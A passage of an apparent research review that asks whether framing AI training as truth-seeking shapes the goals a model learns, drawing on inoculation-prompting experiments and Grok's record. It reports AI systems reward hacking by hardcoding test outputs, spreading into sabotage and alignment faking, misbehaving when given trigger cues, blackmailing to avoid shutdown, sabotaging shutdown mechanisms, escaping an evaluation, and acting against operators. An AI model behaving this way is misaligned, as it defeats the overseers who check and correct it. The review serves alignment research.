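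Honesty and harmlessness are therefore connected, at least in this model, since damaging one damaged the other and restoring honesty partly repaired both. But although the steered model was more honest under pressure than the original, it still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, while the original never did.

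## Experiments that change only the stated purpose of training

Some researchers have tested framing by changing only what they tell a model about the behaviour they are training. They have mostly done this with bad behaviour, because they wanted to stop it from spreading.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

The main technique is *inoculation prompting*, which two teams published in October 2025. Developers use it when training data teach a model both something useful and something harmful. They keep the answers unchanged but add an instruction to produce the harmful part, then remove the instruction after training.

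Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small base model, Qwen-2-7B, on solutions to Python problems. Each problem came with one test, and every solution cheated by writing the expected result directly into the code. A simplified example looks like this:

- Problem: write a function that returns the largest number in a list.
- Visible test: for the list 3, 9, 4, the function must return 9.
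- Training answer: a function that returns 9 for every list.
- Added instruction: "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and should fail on all other inputs.

The training answer passes the visible test but gives the wrong result for the list 2, 5, 1. Passing that test is only a proxy for being correct, so the researchers counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests.

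Models trained with the added instruction cheated less on new problems, and solved more of them correctly, than models trained without it. With two of the four wordings, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, although every training example was a cheat. It had probably learned Python syntax and the habit of following instructions. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to use C#, helped much less, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

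Two of the team's other experiments are closer to goal misgeneralisation, because the training answers were correct. In one, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The researchers selected the reviews so that those mentioning ambience always scored 3 or 4 and the others scored less. Ambience was therefore a proxy for a good review, much as the end of the level was a proxy for the coin. The researchers then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. The model relied on the proxy much less if the training prompt had stated that reviews mentioning ambience score higher, and the best wording of the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

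In the other experiment, users' answers to maths problems were always right during training. A model trained to praise and confirm these answers later agreed with wrong ones too. Telling it during training that the user was correct usually reduced this, but the wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

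So a sentence of explanation can affect which of two goals a model learns from the same correct data. But developers can only name a proxy they know about, and if they know about it, they may also be able to collect data that separate it from the intended goal, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

### Why a request might stop the behaviour spreading

In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model then used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt included an instruction about capitals instead, it still tended to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

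Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1 per cent without the instruction (about 6.6 bits of surprise) and 95 per cent with it (about 0.07 bits). Training raises the probability of the training answers. When the instruction has already made them probable, training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

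Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a small model that Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well, so the explanation may be incomplete.

The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was added to the training prompts, a model trained on insecure code still learned to write it, but bad behaviour spread much less to other tasks. The instruction also helped when the training data consisted of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. If a model treats such answers as signs of a bad character, the instruction provides another explanation for them, so training no longer has to change the model's usual character to fit.

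### Models that learned to cheat on coding tests

Those experiments gave models complete answers to imitate. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic instead used reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, some of which had tests that a model could fool. Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*.

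According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but these other behaviours became much less common. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the reduction as 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic has since begun using this technique to train Claude.

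MacDiarmid's team also tried ordinary safety training on the models that had learned to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues report that this removed the misalignment on tests that resembled chats, but that up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the model had to act as an agent.

These tasks rewarded passing tests as a proxy for writing correct code. The cheating was therefore a response to a badly specified reward, not goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. The spread from cheating to sabotage is closer to goal misgeneralisation, because sabotage was not rewarded. The same weakness could affect an AI trained to find the truth, because developers can reward only the answers that their checks accept. If the AI learned to fool the checks, it might also start to misbehave in other ways.

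MacDiarmid's team suggests that models learn from human text to associate cheating with being bad in general, and that the prompt interrupts this association. This fits OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning can strengthen a malicious character the model can already imitate.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that only a cheating program could pass. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then scored misalignment by combining several measures, including whether a model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat under ordinary instructions scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those trained with an instruction such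 as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

By contrast, Golechha, Black and Bloom found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the open models they tested for a 2026 UK AI Security Institute replication. Most of their tests showed little misalignment even without inoculation, so a benefit would have been hard to detect.

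The cheating doesn't always outlast the instruction either. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time while the training prompt pointed to it, and almost never once the researchers removed that part. These models had apparently learned to cheat only when prompted to. Developers want this from inoculation, but it also means that the tendency to cheat is still in the model.

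### Bad behaviour that returns with a cue

A model that behaves badly only in certain contexts can pass tests that don't include those contexts. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*, and found it after several treatments that had seemed to work.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the original insecure code data, in which users explain that they need insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. When they asked the model the usual unrelated questions, they again found almost no misalignment. They then put the questions in a prompt about preparing materials for a class. This prompt resembled the training data but included a statement that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. On average, 7.1 per cent of answers were now misaligned, including one in which the model said that women belong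 in the kitchen.

Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either prompt, so the class prompt alone wasn't responsible. The result also depends on the model. After the same training and with the same kind of prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time.

Inoculation prompts can become cues. In an earlier experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, the model said it was Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten new copies on the same data, but with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but almost always did when given the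 one from training. Some also claimed it quite often when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". These copies had evidently learned to respond more to some of the instruction's words than to its meaning.

Diluting bad data can hide misalignment in a similar way. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 22.3 per cent when the model was prompted to lay out its answers like Python code. Earlier experiments that mixed good and bad data gave reassuring results, but their tests might have missed problems that appear only with the right cue.

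Anthropic's use of inoculation may be less vulnerable, because its models learn from their own attempts and reason before answering. Dubiński and colleagues imitated these two features separately, using models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions when asked to. When given the original instruction again, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from another model's wrong answers, but 11.6 per cent if it had learned from its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training answers reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. Neither experiment used reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to Claude.

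### Explaining the purpose in advance

Developers can also try to teach a model the intended explanation before the risky training begins. They do this in *midtraining*, a stage between general training on text and later training on conversations or tasks. If this worked, they would not have to control every later prompt.

Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find and fix faults in their tests. After training on them, their Llama model appeared to accept this view on every test of its beliefs. It described cheating favourably, defended the view in debates, and approved of its own cheating answers.

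The researchers then gave the model the same reinforcement learning as before. The models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, all worse than the ordinary cheating models. The documents had already made the model more likely to use blackmail before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers left out the blackmail test.

Another set of documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, had the intended effect. The model didn't already make this association, and after learning to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a company could use far more documents.

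In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a word to try to avoid existing associations. They added it as a new symbol to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model, then trained the model on documents in which AIs behave badly in the mode that symbol names and well everywhere else. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice about money, medicine and extreme sports, with a prompt placing it in that mode, and tested it without the symbol.

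| Model and test prompt | Misaligned answers on the trained topics | Misaligned answers on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No special documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Special documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Special documents, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Special documents, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Special documents, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The documents more than halved misalignment under an ordinary prompt, but prompts containing the word "quarantine" brought back most or all of it. None of the test prompts contained the invented symbol. Before the model trained on dangerous advice, the same prompts had produced almost no misalignment, so the cues caused misalignment only because of that training.

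The meaning of the documents accounted for only part of the benefit. Other versions described an AI that talked about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge in the special mode, or one that behaved well in every mode. On average, these documents still reduced misalignment by about 9 percentage points on the trained topics and 13 on the other tests. Just learning that a special mode exists may help a model keep what it learns in that mode separate.

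More documents didn't always help. Misalignment on the trained topics was 26 per cent in a repeat of the experiment with 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents, but 38 per cent with 1.8 billion. The method was also unreliable in a smaller Nemotron model and had mixed results in a larger one. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better on the trained topics and about as well elsewhere, so O'Brien and colleagues don't recommend their method as a replacement.

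### Training on a written character or constitution

Some developers write a document describing the character or principles they want a model to have, and use it in training. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, a model writes two answers and another model judges which better fits a list of principles, called a constitution. The developers use these judgements to train a scoring model, whose scores become the reward. Changing the constitution therefore changes the training objective as well as the framing, even if the tasks stay the same.

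*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that a model trained on what is good for humanity stated substantially less desire for power than an earlier constitutional model. Jose and Stastny's experiment shows how misleading a model's statements about itself can be. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) more carefully compares a constitution written by Anthropic with one drawn from the views of a representative sample of Americans. The two models had the same training data, settings and random seeds, so any difference between them must come from the constitutions.

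Documents about a model's character come closer to changing only the framing, because the later rewards can stay the same. Kutasov and colleagues used such documents to reduce blackmail. Jose and Stastny describe a 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues in which documents linked a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values. Training a model to show one of these traits then made it more likely to show the other, although the link appeared nowhere in the later training.

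Other results are less encouraging. Khursheed and colleagues trained models on conversations that followed a constitution, and found that adding documents brought no further improvement and increased conditional misalignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined training on documents about AI behaviour. According to Jose and Stastny, this training improved results on tests similar to the documents, but the gains often disappeared in more realistic tests or after the model was trained to reason.

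Changing the reward may have a wider effect. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the improvement persisted when testers tried to undermine it. They didn't compare this with training on documents describing the same traits, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

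### Would it help to say the purpose is truth?

No published experiment appears to have trained one model with truth-seeking wording and another with helpfulness wording while keeping the rewards the same. Researchers could adapt the design of *Collective Constitutional AI* to compare a truth-seeking constitution with a helpfulness constitution. For a purer test of framing, they could use Jose and Stastny's coding tasks and change one sentence of the training prompt.

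The nearest evidence comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who used truth-seeking wording only after training. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. When they later told it "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which is close to Musk's phrase, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, as did copies told to be direct and honest. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not, so the effect of the wording depended on what the model had learned before.

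Framing can therefore change what a model learns, and critics of truth-seeking AI are wrong if they deny this. Models that earned the same rewards for the same cheating turned out very differently depending on one sentence in the prompt. But the critics are right that a developer can't choose a model's goal just by stating it. Jose and Stastny's model accepted the explanation it was given and still became more misaligned than a model that wasn't given it.

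These experiments also suggest a risk in telling a model that its purpose is truth. Inoculation works by making the instruction match what the reward encourages, including bad behaviour. If a model can earn reward by fooling a checker, an instruction to seek the truth creates a mismatch, because every rewarded cheat violates it. A company that told its model to "seek the truth" while rewarding answers that only looked true might therefore get a less trustworthy model than one that said "satisfy the checker". This is an inference from how inoculation seems to work, and it could be wrong, since telling the model to seek the truth might also make it less likely to discover the cheat.

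## Observations of deployed systems: Grok and its competitors

Grok is the main AI system in wide use whose maker presents truth-seeking as a safety strategy. Elon Musk founded xAI (now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI) on the argument that a curious AI would want to keep people around. If the strategy works, Grok should behave better than its competitors. But comparing them can test the strategy only if xAI trains Grok differently from how other companies train their models.

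### How xAI trains Grok

When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk still called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. By then, the company was selling it mainly as a tool for coding and office work.

xAI's own documents describe an ordinary training process. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model first learned from a large body of data, then had extra training in particular skills, and finally went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "on human and synthetic reward signals". The card mentions truth-seeking only in its description of the product's intended use, as a "helpful, truth-seeking AI assistant". An earlier document, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), lists tasks, tool use and examples of correct refusals as the material for the last stage.

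SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is more specific about where the slogan enters: "System prompts steer the model toward honesty and maximal truth-seeking". A *system prompt* is text that a company puts in front of a user's message, so this is framing. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) repeats the statement without the word "maximal". It also lists the subjects of Grok 4.6's reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks: office work, coding, web development, computer-aided design and making software run faster on AI chips. Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the company used a new base model for Grok 4.7, released in September, and gave it harder tasks to work on for longer.

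The rewards do take some account of honesty. xAI says in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that training the model to be honest reduced deception. For Grok 4.20, a language model rated the severity of problems such as deception or *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) in each attempt at a task, and xAI lowered the reward accordingly. This changes the training objective, but it adds a penalty to task rewards rather than replacing them with a reward for knowledge. It also has the weakness that Friedl and colleagues identified, because the penalty applies only to deception the judge recognises, and a model that successfully deceives the judge avoids it.

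xAI may also have selected its data with truth in mind. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares report that Musk hoped to fix Grok by training new versions on data without material that might contaminate its thinking. How far xAI did this is unclear. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave xAI zero for explaining how it acquires its data, and the newer model cards describe the sources only in general terms.

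On this evidence, Grok is mostly an example of reading (c), a conventionally trained model whose maker tells it that its purpose is truth. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about the effects of the slogan and, to a small extent, the honesty penalty, but not about those of a world-understanding objective.

### Three failures in 2025

In May 2025, Grok's account on X began answering posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed the account's prompt without authorisation, instructing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

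In July, Grok's account posted antisemitic accusations and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that an update had left outdated code running for 16 hours. This code contained instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which made Grok echo extremist users. xAI removed the code and said the underlying language model was not responsible.

Musk gave a different account. Yudkowsky and Soares report that he said he had tried and failed to fix the problem through the system prompt, and complained that the cause was in the foundation model itself. Musk also said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

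Others suspected a different part of the prompt. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to two instructions, one telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and the other telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Both seem meant to make Grok seek the truth without deferring to received opinion. If Willison was right, instructions meant to promote truth helped produce some of Grok's worst falsehoods.

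The third failure appeared within days, when xAI released Grok 4. When the news agency AFP asked it "Should we colonize Mars?", Grok first looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject, then gave his opinion as its main answer. The researcher Jeremy Howard asked Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and it again consulted Musk's posts. When Howard asked about New York's mayoral election, Grok looked at polls first, then checked Musk's posts and noted that the recent ones didn't mention the election.

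xAI explained that Grok 4 reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, but that it knew xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. The fix was a new instruction telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. An article from DeepLearning.AI, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, describes the behaviour as less accidental. It presents Grok 4 as designed to challenge conventional wisdom, particularly by weighing posts from X users, including Musk.

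### Wrong goal or bad prompt?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat these events as a public failure of Musk's plan. They think it failed for the reason they had given in their book, which is that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. Musk wanted a tool that gave direct, honest answers and got "a bizarre and sycophantic alien entity". In their view, changing the prompt or cleaning the data won't help, because neither makes a model care about truth.

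The rival explanation is that bad prompts caused these episodes. A capable model follows its instructions, xAI gave Grok bad ones, and the behaviour stopped when the company changed them. On this view, the episodes are evidence about xAI's procedures and reveal little about Grok's learned goals.

The May episode fits the prompting explanation best. By xAI's account, someone told Grok to give a particular response, and it did. A model with no goal of being truthful would have done this, and a fairly honest model that relied too heavily on its operator might have too.

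The July posts are harder to classify. Willison added an objection from another programmer, Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a change of prompt, because a similar change would not make other models behave this way. The prompt may have triggered the posts, but something in the model must have made it respond so badly. Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments on conditional misalignment, where a cue brought out bad behaviour only in models with a particular training history. To settle the matter, someone would have to give the same prompt to several companies' models and to different versions of Grok, and count how often each one misbehaves. Nobody outside xAI has published such a test.

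Consulting Musk's posts looks most like a learned tendency, since xAI's explanation doesn't mention any instruction to do it. Grok also did it skilfully, searching for the relevant posts and assessing which candidate they favoured. An agent whose learned goal was to agree with its owner would behave this way. A more ordinary explanation is that language models learn to predict text, and the opinions of xAI's founder could be a reasonable starting point for predicting those of a character called "Grok, made by xAI". The behaviour shows that Grok did not reliably answer from the evidence, but it doesn't show why.

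None of the three is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, which requires a correct training reward. xAI has not published its rewards in enough detail for anyone to check whether they were correct. If a model is too eager to please, training may have rewarded it for pleasing people. The reward would then be badly specified, and xAI could reduce the problem by changing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares could use the distinction between prompts and goals to argue that if Grok had cared about truth for its own sake, a careless instruction about tone should not have been enough to make it praise Hitler. This is a good argument against the belief that xAI had already built a truth-seeking AI, but a weak one against training for truth, because xAI's documents give no sign that truth was the main thing its training rewarded. The episodes show that xAI's slogan about truth did not make truth Grok's goal,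 as the experiments on framing would lead us to expect.

### Grok's honesty scores

Since August 2025, xAI has published measurements of how often Grok lies, mainly from MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. The figures for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4.1 come from secondary accounts: the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, and Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*.

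| Model | Dishonest answers on MASK | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 43% | 7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | 71.9% | not available |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning (2025) | 49% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning (2025) | 46% | 23% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 27% | 4% |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 0.67%, revised test | 0.01%, different test |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 1.90%, revised test | 0.04%, different test |

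The rate of dishonesty rose and fell a great deal while Musk's description of the company's aim stayed the same, so the description did not cause these changes.

The figure for Grok Code Fast 1 was above the 50 per cent limit in xAI's own risk framework, published a week earlier. xAI replied that the result did not raise serious concerns because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The LessWrong post objected that this reasoning makes little sense for loss of control, and it is right that a coding agent that misreports its work could be more dangerous than a chatbot that flatters people.

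The apparent jump in honesty between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 is hard to interpret because the company changed the test. The new test doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction, but without scores for the older models on the new test, nobody can tell how much of the improvement is real. The company also changed the sycophancy test.

Progress also depended on the measure. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.20 resisted users' factual mistakes better than Grok 4 did, but it adjusted its answers to their beliefs almost as often. In one test, a user asked a factual question and suggested a wrong answer, such as that nitrogen is one of the elements in sodium bicarbonate. Grok 4.20 changed its answer in 4 per cent of cases, down from 7 per cent for Grok 4. In another test, two users with opposite beliefs, for instance about whether aliens are real,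 asked the same question. Grok 4.20's answers to the two users differed substantially in 35 per cent of pairs, compared with 36 per cent for Grok 4.

xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 was more honest than Grok 4 "possibly due to improved instruction-following". The same improvement had an unwelcome side effect. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 per cent of agentic scenarios, compared with 20 per cent for Grok 4.1 and 16 per cent for Grok 4. If xAI is right about the cause, its model scored better on honesty because it had become more obedient, which is different from having acquired a goal of telling the truth.

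Grok 4.5 also showed bias, which is a problem for a model with this purpose. In SpaceXAI's test, it favoured one side of a contentious issue, or gave opinions where it should have stayed neutral, 20.4 per cent of the time. The Grok 4.6 card gives no figure for bias, but it shows that the newer model made unsupported or invented claims in 1.7 per cent of answers, up from 0.98 per cent. The newer model was better at coding and office work. All these differences between Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are small and might be noise, but they don't support the idea that a more capable Grok automatically becomes more truthful.

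### Comparisons with other companies' models

Tests that put several companies' models in the same situation are more useful than a single company's history. *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's 2025 study of whether models would use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, included Grok 3 Beta. In the version of the test with the highest blackmail rates, Grok and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each blackmailed a company executive 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96 per cent of the time. A difference of this size could easily depend on how each model responded to the particular story.

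In Palisade's shutdown tests, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere. In some conditions, models did this up to 97 per cent of the time. Migliarini and colleagues had 23 models argue for or against replacing an AI system, and a version of Grok 4 had the most biased result. The three studies used different measures, but xAI, the company with the truth-seeking slogan, did not have a clearly safer model in any of them.

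Most comparisons of newer models come from the companies that make them, and the results tend to favour the company that ran the test. In Anthropic's data, reported in Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did much better than Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on measures of honesty, sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions.

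SpaceXAI's data favour Grok. One of its tests compares a coding agent's report of its work with the files it left behind. Grok 4.5's reports were completely true 84 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38 per cent for GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. This is a sensible way to measure truthfulness, since it relies on the files rather than a judge's opinion of the answer. But SpaceXAI chose the tasks, has kept the test internal, and compared Grok with only two other models. In SpaceXAI's test of invented claims, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were nearly level, at 0.98 and 1.14 per cent, with Opus 4.8 at 3.35 per cent.

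Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London independently compared how models respond to users with delusions. According to The Guardian (2026), Grok 4.1 was "extremely validating" and often added new material to the delusion, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused or redirected the user. A model whose main goal was truth should have done well in this comparison, because the users' beliefs were false.

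Grok did improve in this area. In xAI's own audit, Grok 4.1 validated persistent delusions in 8 per cent of the relevant scenarios and Grok 4.20 did so in 2 per cent. The company links the change to better training against sycophancy, which seems to have helped after years of describing the product as truth-seeking had not.

### Sabotage, stated wishes and real incidents

The tests most relevant to loss of control concern what a model does when it can act. xAI audited Grok 4.20 with an automated tool that turns handwritten ideas into detailed scenarios and pressures the model to misbehave. The model acted subversively against the user in 14 per cent of the relevant scenarios, down from 23 per cent for Grok 4, and against xAI in 4 per cent, down from 12 per cent. In some of these scenarios the operator was doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village, and Grok acted without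 being asked.

The rate shows that Grok sometimes acts on its own judgement against the people in charge of it. It isn't a simple measure of bad values, because people disagree about whether an AI should intervene in such a case. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards report no test of this kind, although both models are better suited to working alone.

When asked in the same audit what it would choose to do if it had no duties or constraints, Grok said it wanted to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. The theory predicts similar wishes in an agent whose final goal is knowledge, because more intelligence and more copies of itself would help it learn. But AIs in much science fiction also say similar things, and Musk describes xAI's purpose in similar terms, so Grok may have been predicting what a character like itself would say.

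A review of loss-of-control studies by Uuk and colleagues gives a reason to put little weight on such answers. It found that experiments observing deceptive behaviour produced the most robust evidence, whereas tests of models' self-knowledge could not distinguish it from memorised text. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators prioritise behavioural tests over self-reports.

Their review assessed eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the authors rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They then combined the ratings by majority vote:

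- They judged strategic deception, reward hacking, agency, persuasion and self-preservation "weakly plausible", as they did goal misgeneralisation. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments.
- They judged situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", though this result was sensitive to the scoring.
- They called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", because the only two studies pointed in opposite directions.

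The authors attribute the low ratings mainly to weaknesses in the experiments rather than to negative findings. They also acknowledge a possible bias in the other direction, because they chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

Evidence from 2026 partly avoids the worst weakness of this research, its artificial scenarios. The OpenAI agents that broke out of the ExploitGym evaluation attacked real computer systems, without a made-up story to tempt them. Uuk and colleagues considered only systems available up to mid-2025, so their rating doesn't reflect this incident, which makes it harder to dismiss agents' disregard for limits as a product of contrived tests. The incident has less bearing on truth-seeking, because the agents' task was to pass tests and no company has published a comparable case involving an AI trained to understand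 the world.

Comparing companies by counting their published incidents would also be a mistake, because a company that looks harder for misbehaviour and publishes more will appear to have worse-behaved models. The public knows about ExploitGym in detail because outside researchers investigated it. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to audit for deception and scheming, but the model's card doesn't include their findings.

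### Why the companies are not a controlled experiment

Even a large and consistent gap between Grok and its competitors would be hard to interpret, because all the leading companies first train a model to predict text and later reward it for completing tasks. By 2026, Grok's training had moved further toward rewarding task completion. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 both learned from records of how programmers use Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX has acquired. Grok 4.6 also learned from examples that Grok 4.5 had generated, which may have passed on tendencies as well as skills.

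The companies also put different amounts of effort into safety. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the model came out in July without a system card, which usually describes a model's risks and how they were tested. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, lists loss of control as one of the two main kinds of risk the company considers. If Grok 4 behaved worse than Claude, the reason could be that xAI had done less safety training, and a defender of truth-seeking could fairly say that the idea had not been properly tested. Good results are also hard to interpret, since Grok 4.5's low rate of dishonesty might come from the penalty for lying, the new scoring, or some undisclosed change.

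It is also hard to tell whether a model is behaving as it would in ordinary use. In 9 per cent of xAI's audit scenarios, Grok 4.20's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and xAI points out that the model could have identified other scenarios as possible tests without mentioning it. If one company's models recognise tests more often than another's, their scores may differ even if they behave the same in ordinary use.

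xAI could learn more from a comparison within its own company. It could train two copies of a base model on the same tasks, with the penalty for dishonesty in only one of them, and test both on unfamiliar jobs where lying was not the only way to misbehave. It could then run each copy with and without the sentence about truth-seeking in its system prompt. This would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the framing, which the public record can't do, although it would still not test a model trained mainly to understand the world.

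Comparisons between products have become less reliable. In October 2026, Musk announced that Grok Bot, the company's system for dividing work among AI agents, would also use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and image and music models from other companies. The choice of model would depend on "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome", according to Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*. Some of the work users see under the name Grok may therefore come from a model xAI did not train.
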